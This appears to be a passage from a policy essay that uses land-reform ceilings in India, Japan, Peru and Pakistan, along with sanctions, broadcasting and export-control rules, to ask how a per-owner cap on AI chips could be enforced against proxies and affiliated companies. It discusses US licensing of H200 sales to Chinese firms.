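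The timing doesn't fit a simple political explanation well. The Left Front, a coalition led by the Communist Party of India (Marxist), won the state in 1977 with an absolute majority and a commitment to land reform. By then the government already held most of the surplus land in Bardhan and Mookherjee's sample, and the Left Front took little more. The rival Congress party had governed for most of the previous thirty years, though it was not solely responsible for the earlier acquisitions. Left parties briefly shared power in the late 1960s, when peasant groups occupied land that they believed landlords were hiding. After 1977, a willing government with allies in most villages still ran into lawsuits, missing returns and disputed families.

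The Left Front did more with land the state already held. It issued 70 to 75 percent of all the titles that landless households in the sample received up to 1998, and it registered tenants to protect them from eviction. Even so, the state had taken about 16 percent of farmland in the sample villages and distributed less than 6 percent. Bardhan and Mookherjee offer three possible reasons:

- some of the land was still in litigation;
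- local landowners obstructed its distribution, because labourers with their own plots would demand higher wages;
- elected officials lent the land out in return for political support or bribes.

They hear the third explanation most often. If it is right, the cap partly replaced landlords with local politicians who could decide each year who farmed.

Kerala started even earlier, electing a communist government in 1957 that soon proposed a far-reaching land law. The central government dismissed the state government in 1959, and a strong version of the law took effect only in 1970, under a communist-led coalition. More than a million tenants then gained rights to the land they farmed, but the ceiling yielded fewer than 100,000 acres for distribution. That was less than 2 percent of the state's farmland, close to the national average.

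The same government, officials and peasant unions succeeded with tenancy reform but achieved little with the land ceiling, so political will cannot explain the difference. Landowners had had more than twelve years to divide their estates, the law exempted plantations, and Kerala's dense population left fewer large farms to cap. Tenants also knew which plots they were claiming and from whom, so they could report much more than a landless labourer hoping for a share of unidentified surplus land.

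### Close elections in 89 villages

Even within West Bengal, some villages received much more land than others under the same law and state government. Bardhan and Mookherjee used these differences to study what makes local politicians carry out reform. They collected yearly records for 89 villages in fifteen districts from 1974 to 1998, covering land titles, tenant registrations and, from 1978, the Left's share of seats on elected village councils.

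The study compared three accounts of politicians' motives. If ideology drives reform, land reform should increase as the Left wins more seats. If politicians care only about winning votes, both parties should adopt the same policy, and the Left's share of seats should make no difference. In the third account, politicians want votes, but reform takes effort or means giving up bribes. They therefore work hardest at reform when elections are close, so reform first rises with the Left's share and later falls.

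The third account rests on how much weight a party gives to each group of voters. In simplified form,

weight = w + k/φ

where w is how much the party itself cares about the group, k is how much the group's votes respond to policy, and φ is the party's chance of winning. As the chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, the second term falls by 44 percent. A party that expects to win anyway can afford to neglect voters who want land.

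Popular parties may win in villages that want reform for other reasons, so Bardhan and Mookherjee also estimated the Left's local share from an outside factor, Congress's strength in the national parliament, which affected Left and Congress strongholds differently. With or without this correction, they found no evidence that reform increased steadily with Left control. Most estimates showed reform rising and then falling with the Left's share, as the third account predicts. In the simpler comparisons, reform peaked at or below the Left's average share of 69 percent, so many villages were already past the peak. The share of land under new titles also jumped in the year before local elections.

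The evidence for a rise and fall is weaker than the evidence against a steady increase. The rise and fall depends on the period and on how one measures reform, and the estimate is much less precise without the years 1974 to 1977. The study also concerns local councillors, and it acknowledges that the Left Front at state level did a great deal to put reform on the agenda. It measures how much land officials gave out and how many tenants they registered, so it doesn't show whether close elections also help officials find land held through nominees.

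A related paper, *Evolution of Land Distribution in West Bengal 1967-2004* (Bardhan, Luca and colleagues, 2011), found that land reform's direct effect on who owned what was insignificant compared with the effects of household division, migration and land sales. In the 89 villages, holdings of up to five acres grew from 57 to 74 percent of privately acquired land between 1978 and 1998. Although West Bengal was India's most successful case of land reform by area distributed, most of the change in its large holdings had other causes.

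### Can successes born of war settle it?

A sceptic can object that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea can't show whether capacity, politics or wording made the difference, because war and foreign rule changed all three at once. And because the three countries shared the same advantages, they count as little more than one observation.

The objection is right about comparisons between countries, but Japan also allows a comparison over time. Its land records and landlords stayed much the same between the weak law of December 1945 and the strong one of October 1946. The wording changed because the American occupiers rejected the first version. The weak law never ran its course, so we can't tell how much land changed hands because of the better wording. The occupiers had no ties to the landlords, so the case also meets Albertus's first condition, a split between rulers and landowners.

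Peru is a better answer because it had neither war nor occupation. By 1980, the officers who seized power in 1968 had taken about 15,000 properties with 45 percent of the country's farmland. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, Albertus's study of the case, finds that the land went to rural workers in the middle of the income scale, who were the most able to organise resistance if left out. Kay points out that much of the land became cooperative or state farms, and that indigenous communities who had received nothing later invaded some of these farms. Peru is therefore good evidence about taking land from the rich, but weaker evidence about spreading control of it.

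| Case | Rulers' relation to landowners | Main weakness in law or enforcement | Share of farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1968–80 | Military government hostile to them | Much land went to collective farms | 45% taken |
| Japan, from 1946 | Occupying army owed them nothing | Forests left out | 30–40% redistributed |
| West Bengal, to 1992 | Congress, then the Left Front | Half of owners filed no return | 6.7% distributed |
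| Pakistan, 1959 | Military government relied on them | Limit per individual | About 5% taken |
| Kerala | Communist-led coalitions | Long notice, plantations exempt | Under 2% distributed |
| India as a whole, to 1992 | Landowners influential in many states | Adult sons, exemptions, late enforcement | 1.3% distributed |

Of the three explanations, politics fits these cases best. No government that relied on large landowners took much of their land, and the two largest transfers came from rulers who did not need landowners' support. But a willing government can still fail. In Kerala, an institution that the elected communists did not control removed them from office, and by the time their successors could act, landowners had prepared.

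The wording of the law has a smaller effect. India's declared surplus roughly tripled between 1973 and 1986 under the tighter second wave of laws, but part of the increase came from lower limits. Some of it may also have come from the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi suspended normal democratic politics and made enforcing the ceilings a priority.

The effect of capacity is the hardest to judge, because no case here combines excellent records and trained staff with a government that opposed reform. West Bengal after 1977 comes closest to the reverse, a committed government with weak capacity, and its experience suggests that poor records limit even a government that wants reform.

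### If the government needs the companies

Nobody has tested these explanations on a compute cap, but they lead to different predictions. A government might store its data with the companies it would cap, use their models in its army and count on their investment for economic growth.

If the political explanation is right, this government will pass no cap, or one too high to affect the companies it needs. If it does pass a low cap, it will exempt defence work and other projects it values, and officials will enforce the rest mainly against companies without allies in government. But if the rulers come to see a company as a rival, they might act quickly, especially where a president can do so without the legislature. By the reasoning of Davies and colleagues, they might also give the surplus chips to a loyal company, which would transfer power without spreading it.

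AI companies may be better protected by dependence than landlords were, because tenants could carry on without their landlords. Before breaking up its main cloud provider, a government would have to be sure someone else could keep its systems running. It would be in a stronger position if it first spread its contracts among several suppliers or built some capacity of its own.

If capacity decides the outcome, the same government would fail at first because the companies have the records and employ most of the people who understand them. Enforcement should improve as the state builds a register of chips and hires engineers, even if the same politicians stay in power. If wording decides it, a law that counts related companies together and disregards late transfers should work from the start. Courts would apply it whatever ministers wanted, as the Philippine judges eventually did at Hacienda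 Luisita.

Bardhan and Mookherjee's result suggests that elections, especially close ones, could push a dependent government to enforce a cap. But the village councils were giving out land that voters wanted for themselves, and by 1998 one household in seven had received a plot. Few voters would receive any chips, so the pressure would have to come from people who fear concentrated power or from companies that hope to buy the surplus, and the companies are much better placed to lobby.

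The easiest way to tell the explanations apart would be to see how legislators respond after owners find a loophole. Uttar Pradesh closed its partnership loophole in 1975, Pakistan kept applying its limit to individuals through three laws, and the Philippine Congress left the share option open for 21 years. If AI companies openly placed their excess chips in subsidiaries and the legislature did not amend the law for several sessions, careless drafting would no longer be a plausible explanation.

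## Deciding who counts as one owner

A law that counts related companies as one owner needs a test for when companies are related. Legislators have written such tests for land, sanctions, broadcasting and tax, and owners can evade each test in a different way.

| Tool | What officials must establish | How owners can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a family's holdings | Who belongs to the family | Use friends, or divide the family on paper |
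| Percentage of ownership | Who holds which shares | Stop just below the threshold, or share the stake with allies |
| Control in fact | Who gives the orders | Give them informally and leave no record |
| Reference date | Who held what on that day | Backdate documents, or act on early rumours |
| Reversed burden of proof | Whether the owner's evidence is genuine | Prepare convincing papers for a sham deal |
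| Register of beneficial owners | Whether the entries are true | File a false name, or use an exempt kind of company |

### Families and dates

Counting a family's land together removes the reason to transfer it between family members, as the Supreme Court of India noted in its 1980 judgment on West Bengal's land ceiling. But it also gives families a reason to dispute who belongs to them. West Bengal treated a widowed or divorced daughter with young children as a separate family, so a family over the ceiling could keep more land through a daughter's divorce on paper. Other states allowed separate ceilings for adult sons, which let families keep more land without such a divorce.

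A reference date works only if officials can prove what an owner held on that day. Escorts Farms tried to get round its reference date by claiming an oral lease from 1969. Chip transfers are harder to backdate because the seller and the shipper also keep records. However, unlike farmland, nearly all of which already exists on the reference date, most of the chips an AI company will own in five years may not exist yet. Officials can use a past date to undo a hurried transfer of old chips, but the company can still order its next batch through a new proxy.

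### Counting shares

For companies, the usual test is a percentage of shares. Suppose company A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 60 percent of C. Under a 50 percent test, an official follows the chain one link at a time. B counts as A's because A owns a majority of it, and C counts as A's because B owns a majority of it, so all of C's chips go into A's total. If C paid out a dollar of profit and B passed on its part, A would receive only 36 cents, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With five such links, A would receive less than 8 cents but could still choose the board of every company in the chain.

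For a cap meant to spread power, counting all of C's chips is the better method, because A can direct all of them. If the law counted only A's economic share, A could direct 100,000 chips through C while adding only 36,000 to its total, and it could reduce the 36,000 further by adding more companies to the chain.

The 50 percent test fails when allied companies jointly own another company. Suppose three allies each own 33 percent of company C, and its employees own the last 1 percent. Nobody has a majority, so C counts as an independent owner with its own cap. If the cap is 100,000 chips and each of the four companies has 90,000, all of them comply. If the law divided C's chips among its shareholders in proportion to their stakes, each ally would have 119,700 and be over the cap.

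Sanctions officials face the same problem, and the United States and Britain handle it differently. The US Treasury adds sanctioned people's stakes together and blocks any company in which they total 50 percent or more. A company with three sanctioned owners holding 33 percent each is therefore blocked, because their stakes total 99 percent. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) would not add the stakes together unless, for example, the owners had a joint arrangement, according to its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*. *UK Russian Sanctions Updated Guidance on Ownership and Control*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that sanctioned people could apparently own an entire company between them without subjecting it to the asset freeze. It adds that a joint arrangement is harder to prove than the total of the owners' stakes.

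Britain also requires more than 50 percent, so an owner with exactly half meets the American ownership test but not the British one. Crowell & Moring's *UK Government Seeks Evidence on Ownership and Control in Financial Sanctions Regulations* reports that officials are exploring changes to both rules.

A compute cap cannot simply copy the US Treasury's method of adding owners' stakes together. The Treasury adds up the stakes of people on a list, but a cap applies to everyone, and the stakes of all a company's shareholders always total 100 percent. The law would have to define which shareholders are allies or divide the company's chips among all of them. One workable combination would be to count all the chips toward a majority owner's cap if there is one, and otherwise to divide them in proportion to shareholding.

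### The affiliates rule

The US Commerce Department applied a 50 percent test to exports in 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with certain goods. Before the change, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally distinct foreign subsidiary unless BIS had listed it separately. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could evade the restrictions by founding new companies, which BIS then had to find and add one by one.

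From 29 September 2025, the affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities together owned 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. In a BIS example, one listed company owns 35 percent of company C and another owns 15 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. They also apply to company D because C owns half of it, even though the two listed companies' combined economic share of D is 25 percent.

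The rule also shifted much of the work of tracing ownership from officials to sellers. A seller who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to determine the share, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping. A seller who got the ownership wrong could be liable even if the mistake was unknowing. This gave sellers a strong reason to check, but also a reason to turn away honest customers whose ownership was hard to trace.

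A listed company could respond by reducing its stake to 49 percent. BIS treated a significant minority stake or a shared board member as a warning sign that called for further checks, and it could still list such a company by name. It also asked the public whether to lower the threshold.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, following a trade deal with China. The suspension applied to companies from every country, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged it to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. As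 drafted, the rule closed a loophole, but the government found it more useful as something to trade. The government still looks through subsidiaries in some cases. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of November 2026 treats some cloud customers according to where their ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### Control without ownership

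Owners can also give up their shares but still control the company. Morrison Foerster's *OFSI Issues Long-Awaited Guidance on Ownership and Control* cites an official British alert from July 2022 about sanctioned people transferring shareholdings to relatives and close contacts. Britain has a second test, based on whether a sanctioned person could get a company to follow his wishes. It is meant to stop people from "hiding behind complex company structures, trusts or proxies", according to OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026).

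OFSI's *Ownership and control* acknowledges that firms find this test harder to apply than a percentage. Global Sanctions' *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (2026) says the 42 responses reported the most trouble with the sanctions on Russia and in cases involving trusts, state-linked companies and people with political connections. In Mints v National Bank Trust (2023), England's Court of Appeal remarked that on a broad reading President Putin could be said to control everything in Russia. Soon afterwards, a High Court judge preferred a narrower reading, which looks at the influence a person actually has over a company. A broad control test for compute could have a similar result, because a government with emergency powers could be said to control every data centre in the country.

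American television is a well-documented example of control without ownership. Federal law bars a company from owning stations that together reach more than 39 percent of the country's television households, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also limits how many stations it may own in one local market. A company at its limit can have a friendly firm, called a sidecar in the industry, hold the licence for another station, and then run that station under contract. The company may produce the news, sell the advertising, guarantee the sidecar's loans and hold an option to buy the station.

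In 2001 the FCC fined Sinclair Broadcast Group $40,000 over its control of Glencairn, a sidecar that was a separate company on paper. The mother of Sinclair's controlling shareholders had a large interest in Glencairn.

In a later case, Nexstar sold the New York station WPIX in 2019 to stay within the national limit when it bought Tribune Media, but kept an option to buy it back. It passed the option to Mission Broadcasting, which bought WPIX at the end of 2020 for $75 million and had Nexstar run it. In March 2024 the FCC found that Nexstar was controlling the station and was therefore over the limit. It proposed fines of about $1.2 million for Nexstar and $612,000 for Mission, which would hardly deter anyone from keeping a $75 million station. The more serious threat was the FCC's demand that Mission sell WPIX to an unrelated buyer, unless Nexstar bought it and gave up enough other stations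 to comply.

The FCC decides who controls a station by looking at who makes decisions about programming, staff and finances. An official enforcing a compute cap could ask who decides what runs on the chips, who employs the engineers and who bears the debt. Questions like these can expose a sidecar, but someone has to investigate each case, and the FCC's answer on WPIX came more than three years after the purchase.

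A numerical test for contracts is quicker. In 2014 the FCC decided that a company that sold more than 15 percent of another local station's weekly advertising time would count as having an ownership interest in that station. It repealed the rule in 2017. A compute law could similarly count a data centre towards the cap of any customer that takes more than a fixed share of its capacity, though customers would have reason to stay just below that share.

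### Letting nominees keep the property

India has tried to make nominees less reliable by refusing to help the real owner get the property back. In 1972 the government asked its Law Commission whether to prohibit benami holdings. Indian courts had long accepted them, and a British judge had called the practice "quite unobjectionable". The commission considered three options:

- making benami transactions a crime;
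- barring the real owner from enforcing his claim in court;
- presuming that property bought in a close relative's name was a gift to that relative.

The Law Commission of India's *Benami Transactions* (1988) says the commission had thought the first option unlikely to work and the third too dependent on the parties' intentions. The commission had recommended the second, which in effect makes the nominee the owner.

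The government acted on this about fifteen years later, with an emergency ordinance in May 1988 and then an act of parliament. The act barred the real owner from suing for the property or using his ownership as a defence if the nominee sued him. It also made new benami transactions a crime and allowed the state to take benami property without payment. But a man could still buy property in the name of his wife or unmarried daughter, and the act exempted joint families and trustees, so some of the most trustworthy proxies remained available.

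Judges could enforce the bar on lawsuits without new officials, since they only had to reject the owner's claim. Seizure by the state required a procedure, and the government never put a working one in place. In 2017 a minister said the act had gone unused for more than 28 years because of "inherent defects", according to Taxscan's *Benami Transactions*.

In the earlier chip example, where the state pays $20,000 a chip, such a bar could deter evasion by itself. If the company expected disloyal proxies to keep a third of the hidden chips, evasion would not be profitable even if officials never detected it. But the bar deters only owners who doubt their proxies, so it would do little to stop evasion through subsidiaries.

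A 2016 amendment set up the missing procedure. An official attaches the property, which stops anyone from selling it, and a separate authority then decides whether to confirm the attachment. If it does, the state can confiscate the property. Offenders face up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 25 percent of the property's market value.

Confiscation partly undermines the older bar. When the bar was the only rule used in practice, a nominee who turned on the real owner could keep the land. Since 2016, a nominee who admits the arrangement loses the land to the state and may be prosecuted, so he has more reason to stay silent. In 2018 the tax department began offering informants up to 10 million rupees, which gives other people who know of the arrangement a reason to report it.

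By January 2018 officials had attached property worth over 35 billion rupees in more than 900 cases, according to Taxscan. But the deciding authority had confirmed only five attachments, worth 1.5 billion rupees. One of the five involved a property company that had acquired about 50 acres in other people's names. By the end of June 2018 there were 24 special enforcement units and more than 1,600 attachments worth 43 billion rupees, according to the tax website ABCAUS.

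Enforcement then slowed. Business Standard found that officials issued 430 notices in the financial year 2019–20 and 154 in 2021–22, and that no figures on past convictions were available. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, but the August 2022 court ruling that weakened the law came too late to have caused any of it.

In that ruling, the Supreme Court held that the state could not prosecute anyone or confiscate property over transactions made before 25 October 2016. This would have protected the oldest nominee arrangements, just as late reference dates had protected early transfers under the land ceilings. The court also struck down the criminal and confiscation provisions of the 1988 act. Because nobody in the case had challenged those provisions, it recalled the judgment on 18 October 2024 and ordered a new hearing (Supreme Court of India, *Union of India & Anr Versus M/s Ganpati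 Dealcom Pvt Ltd*, 2024).

The 2024 recall order allowed parties to seek a review of other cases decided under the old ruling. But in 2025 the court refused the government such a review, holding that the later overruling of a precedent is no ground for one, as Mittal (2025) reports in *SC's 2024 Order Allowing Union To Seek Review Of Benami Act Cases*. Ordinary cases are also slow. An appellate tribunal only recently upheld a 2019 attachment of 53 million rupees, according to Hindustan Times' *Tribunal upholds ₹5.3 crore attachment linked to Satyendar Jain* (2026).

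### Registers and false identities

Officials would have less to investigate if every company had to name its beneficial owners. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies, an estimated 32 million, to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control. But since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted every company formed in the United States, which leaves only foreign companies that register to do business there.

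Even the original law would have done little to help enforce a compute cap. It exempted both large operating companies, which already had staff, offices and tax records, and their wholly owned subsidiaries. An AI company could have put its excess chips into such a subsidiary without reporting anything.

The European Union still requires its members to keep registers, but has restricted who can read them. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive opens the registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to write this into national law. Public authorities have separate access, so the restriction would matter less to a compute office than to outsiders checking its work.

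European registers generally use an ownership threshold of 25 percent. If five people each own 20 percent of a company and none controls it in another way, the company names its senior managers instead of an owner.

Registers also depend on what people file and what officials accept. In July 2026, Indian tax investigators found 170 land registration files with significant irregularities in Jaisalmer district, according to IANS's *I-T department seizes land registration records worth over Rs 150 crore* (2026). Many lacked the buyer's tax number, which is mandatory for sales of that value.

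*The Sybil Attack* (2002), a computer science paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, explains why somebody has to check identities. In an open network whose members know one another only through messages, one member can pose as many by using many names. Without an authority that certifies identities, the others can only test whether each name has its own resources, for example by sending all of them a puzzle to solve within a minute.

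Douceur showed how such tests fail. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can solve ρ puzzles, rounded down, in the same minute and pass as that many members. If the puzzles go out at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and claim any number of names. Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because enough false members can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority one actor can always pose as many members, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

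A government is better placed than a computer on such a network, since it can demand passports and bank records. But it registers companies without checking that they are independent of one another, so separate company numbers don't show that the owners are separate. If a compute office accepted a company as independent because it had its own office, staff and capital, the richest owners, whom the cap is meant to restrain, could equip the most proxies. Douceur's point about timing also applies, because inspectors who visit two data centres a month apart could count the same movable servers twice, or miss servers that the owner had moved elsewhere. And no single authority certifies owners across borders, so a national office may have to rely on a foreign registry that does few checks.

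### When a lab rents from its part-owner

Ties between AI developers and cloud companies are hard to classify under any of these tests, even when nobody is hiding anything. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, along with certain consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

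The terms have changed since then. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes or board seats, according to court documents that the *New York Times* obtained. In November 2025, Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

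A 50 percent test would treat all these companies as separate. A test that joined any two companies with a shareholding between them would instead combine too many. Microsoft has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google and Amazon have stakes in Anthropic, so all five would count as one owner, leaving almost no other owners to compare it with when applying a cap.

A simplified example shows how much compliance with a cap can depend on the rule for deciding who counts as one owner. Suppose the cap is one million chips, and a cloud company owns 900,000 chips and 27 percent of a lab. The lab rents 400,000 of those chips and another 200,000 from an unrelated provider.

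| Rule | Cloud company's total | Lab's total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips count for their owner | 900,000 | 0 |
| Chips count for their user | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Chips count for both | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Same, and the cloud company also counts 27% of what the lab rents elsewhere | 954,000 | 600,000 |
| The two companies are one owner | 1,100,000 jointly | 1,100,000 jointly |

Only the last rule puts anyone over the cap, and only if its threshold is 25 percent rather than 50. Even then, the cloud company could sell a few shares and take a larger part of the lab's revenue instead, with little change in its influence.

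If a cap is meant to spread power, there is a good case for counting rented chips toward both the lab that rents them and the cloud company that owns them. The lab decides what to train on them, and the cloud company can raise the price or decline to renew the contract. This counts the same chips twice, but the totals under a cap don't need to add up to the number of chips in the country. Ordinary cloud companies would object that they don't direct their customers' work. A law could address this by counting rented chips only toward the customer when the contract is long and the provider can't easily end it.

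Deciding whether to treat the two companies as one is harder, because it depends on contract terms that outsiders rarely see. A law could combine several of the tools above by presuming that a lab and a cloud company are one owner, unless they prove otherwise, if the cloud company holds at least 10 percent of the lab and supplies more than half its compute. In the example, the cloud company supplies two-thirds of the lab's compute, so the presumption would apply. The lab could rebut it by showing that the cloud company has no say over its research and that it could move its work elsewhere within a few months. Officials would then have to check whether the second supplier had the chips, since a lab could sign a standby contract it never expected to use.

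## What happened when the United States limited AI chips per buyer

The United States limited AI chips to hold back China, not to spread power among Chinese companies. The limits can show how well officials count chips and trace owners, but not whether a cap that worked would leave power less concentrated.

Officials also have an easier task than those who enforced land ceilings, because they can block a sale instead of taking away what someone already owns. A seller needs a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the affiliates rule, before shipping American chips to a Chinese company. This is closer to Japan's later system of approving buyers before a sale.

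### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration made the first attempt in its last week, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It divided countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could get the most advanced chips without a licence if they met certain requirements, according to *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Each remaining country had a fixed allocation for 2025 to 2027.

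The rules for the last group of countries also covered individual companies. A company that met security conditions could apply for a status that let its data centres receive more chips. Small orders needed no licence.

A small-order exemption would have been much easier to exploit through proxies than a country's allocation. Founding a second company in the same country does not raise that country's allocation, because both companies draw on it. But if the exemption covered 1,000 chips a year (an invented figure), a buyer who wanted 20,000 would need only nineteen proxies, and each order would look harmless unless sellers added up the orders of related companies.

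Nobody found out how buyers would have responded to the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but most companies did not have to comply until 15 May (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The withdrawal also cast doubt on an older requirement. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent was in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement into the section that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then stopped enforcing, and sellers asked whether it still applied. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, a year after announcing the withdrawal. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced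 Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied and added that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they had for the time being. Sellers could therefore plausibly claim for a year to be unsure whether they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

### From 75,000 chips to 150,000

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The bureau would review export license applications for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X, case by case instead of normally refusing them.

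The January rule limits quantity only by product, not by buyer. The computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received of the same chip. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could have 500,000, however many companies bought them. Proxies are useless against this kind of limit because officials only have to add up what the seller ships. But the limit would let a single company buy all 500,000, so it could not replace a cap per entity in a law meant to spread power.

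In March 2026, officials were separately considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AMD's MI325X would have counted towards the same limit, so a buyer could not have doubled its allowance by also buying from AMD.

The best evidence of what BIS did next is a set of normally confidential licensing records, which the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

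| Group | Chips approved | Most it could have had under one limit of 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | 457,868 | not known |

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, each got 150,000 chips, twice the cap of 75,000 that officials had discussed. Each group got 75,000 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD through two of its units. By the formula used earlier, a buyer that wants 150,000 chips under a cap of 75,000 needs one proxy, and a second unit of the same group was enough to serve as one.

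Neither group had to deceive anyone, since BIS approved the applications. The number 75,000 appears too often to be a coincidence, so officials were probably applying some limit. They may have applied it to each supplier or to each unit, or they may have dropped the idea of counting AMD's chips together with Nvidia's. The records fit all three explanations and do not show whether BIS ever adopted a cap for whole groups. If it did not, ByteDance and Tencent broke no limit, and the case is like Pakistan's 1959 ceiling, which families could lawfully multiply because it applied to each person.

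This weakens the defenders' hope that a cap will hold if officials can see who is behind each buyer. Officials at BIS could see that two units of Tencent belonged to Tencent, but they lacked either a binding rule that counted the two as one buyer or the will to apply it. The administration also had a reason to approve sales, since Trump had announced that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

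If BIS had counted each group's companies as one buyer, the two groups' totals would have been 150,000 chips lower, a reduction equal to 17 percent of everything BIS approved. The difference matters only moderately for restraining China, because other Chinese companies could have bought those chips instead. It would have mattered more if the policy had aimed to spread power, since the extra chips went to two of China's largest technology groups.

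### Few of the chips arrived

As of 11 May 2026, the records listed the approved chips as not shipped. In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. That is 13 percent of the 75,000 that officials had discussed, and less than 7 percent of what Tencent and ByteDance had permission to buy.

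Beijing's import limits restricted these companies more tightly than Washington's limits did. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding some licences.

Critics have sometimes treated the approvals as shipments. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said that more than 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Four companies on that list, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, account for 31 percent of the approvals, so his figure is right for approvals but is little evidence of where chips went.

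The gap also limits what we can learn about evasion from the episode. A company that has received 10,000 chips has no reason to set up a proxy to get past a limit of 75,000. The licences show how BIS counted buyers on paper, but the limit never faced the same pressure as India's ceilings, which applied to owners who already held more than the law allowed.

### Approved companies with empty offices

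A licensing office can apply a limit per buyer only if it knows who the buyers are. In November 2026, *New York Times* reporters visited the addresses of two Chinese companies that BIS had approved and found empty offices. The receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

One of them, New Matrix, had permission to assemble H200s into servers. Its registered address was an empty building in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging in place of lights, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. New Matrix was about seventeen months old. Company records linked its owner to a Chinese private equity fund that the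 United States had blacklisted in 2024.

Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, but no government has confirmed this. The office may have been empty because the company was new and had not yet moved in, though that would not explain why the managers had never heard of it.

The second company, Maginfra, shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same investigation. The article counts about two dozen licensed companies. When the House committee released its records, it similarly alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

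A percentage test, such as the suspended affiliates rule, misses signs of control such as shared staff and patents. Officials would have had to investigate each company to follow up on those signs, as American broadcasting regulators do with sidecars.

The January rule relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. The exporter had to do the following:

- certify that the chips were not for military use and that no blacklisted company was a party to the deal;
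- describe the buyer's security and its checks on its own customers;
- list any customers in China and seven other countries, or with a parent there, who would use the chips remotely;
- have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment.

The laboratory could not have a financial stake in any party to the deal. It could confirm that a chip was an H200 and no faster, but not who would use it in Beijing. As in Uttar Pradesh, people with an interest in the outcome gave the first account of the facts. BIS promised to check the other statements routinely, by whatever methods it thought appropriate.

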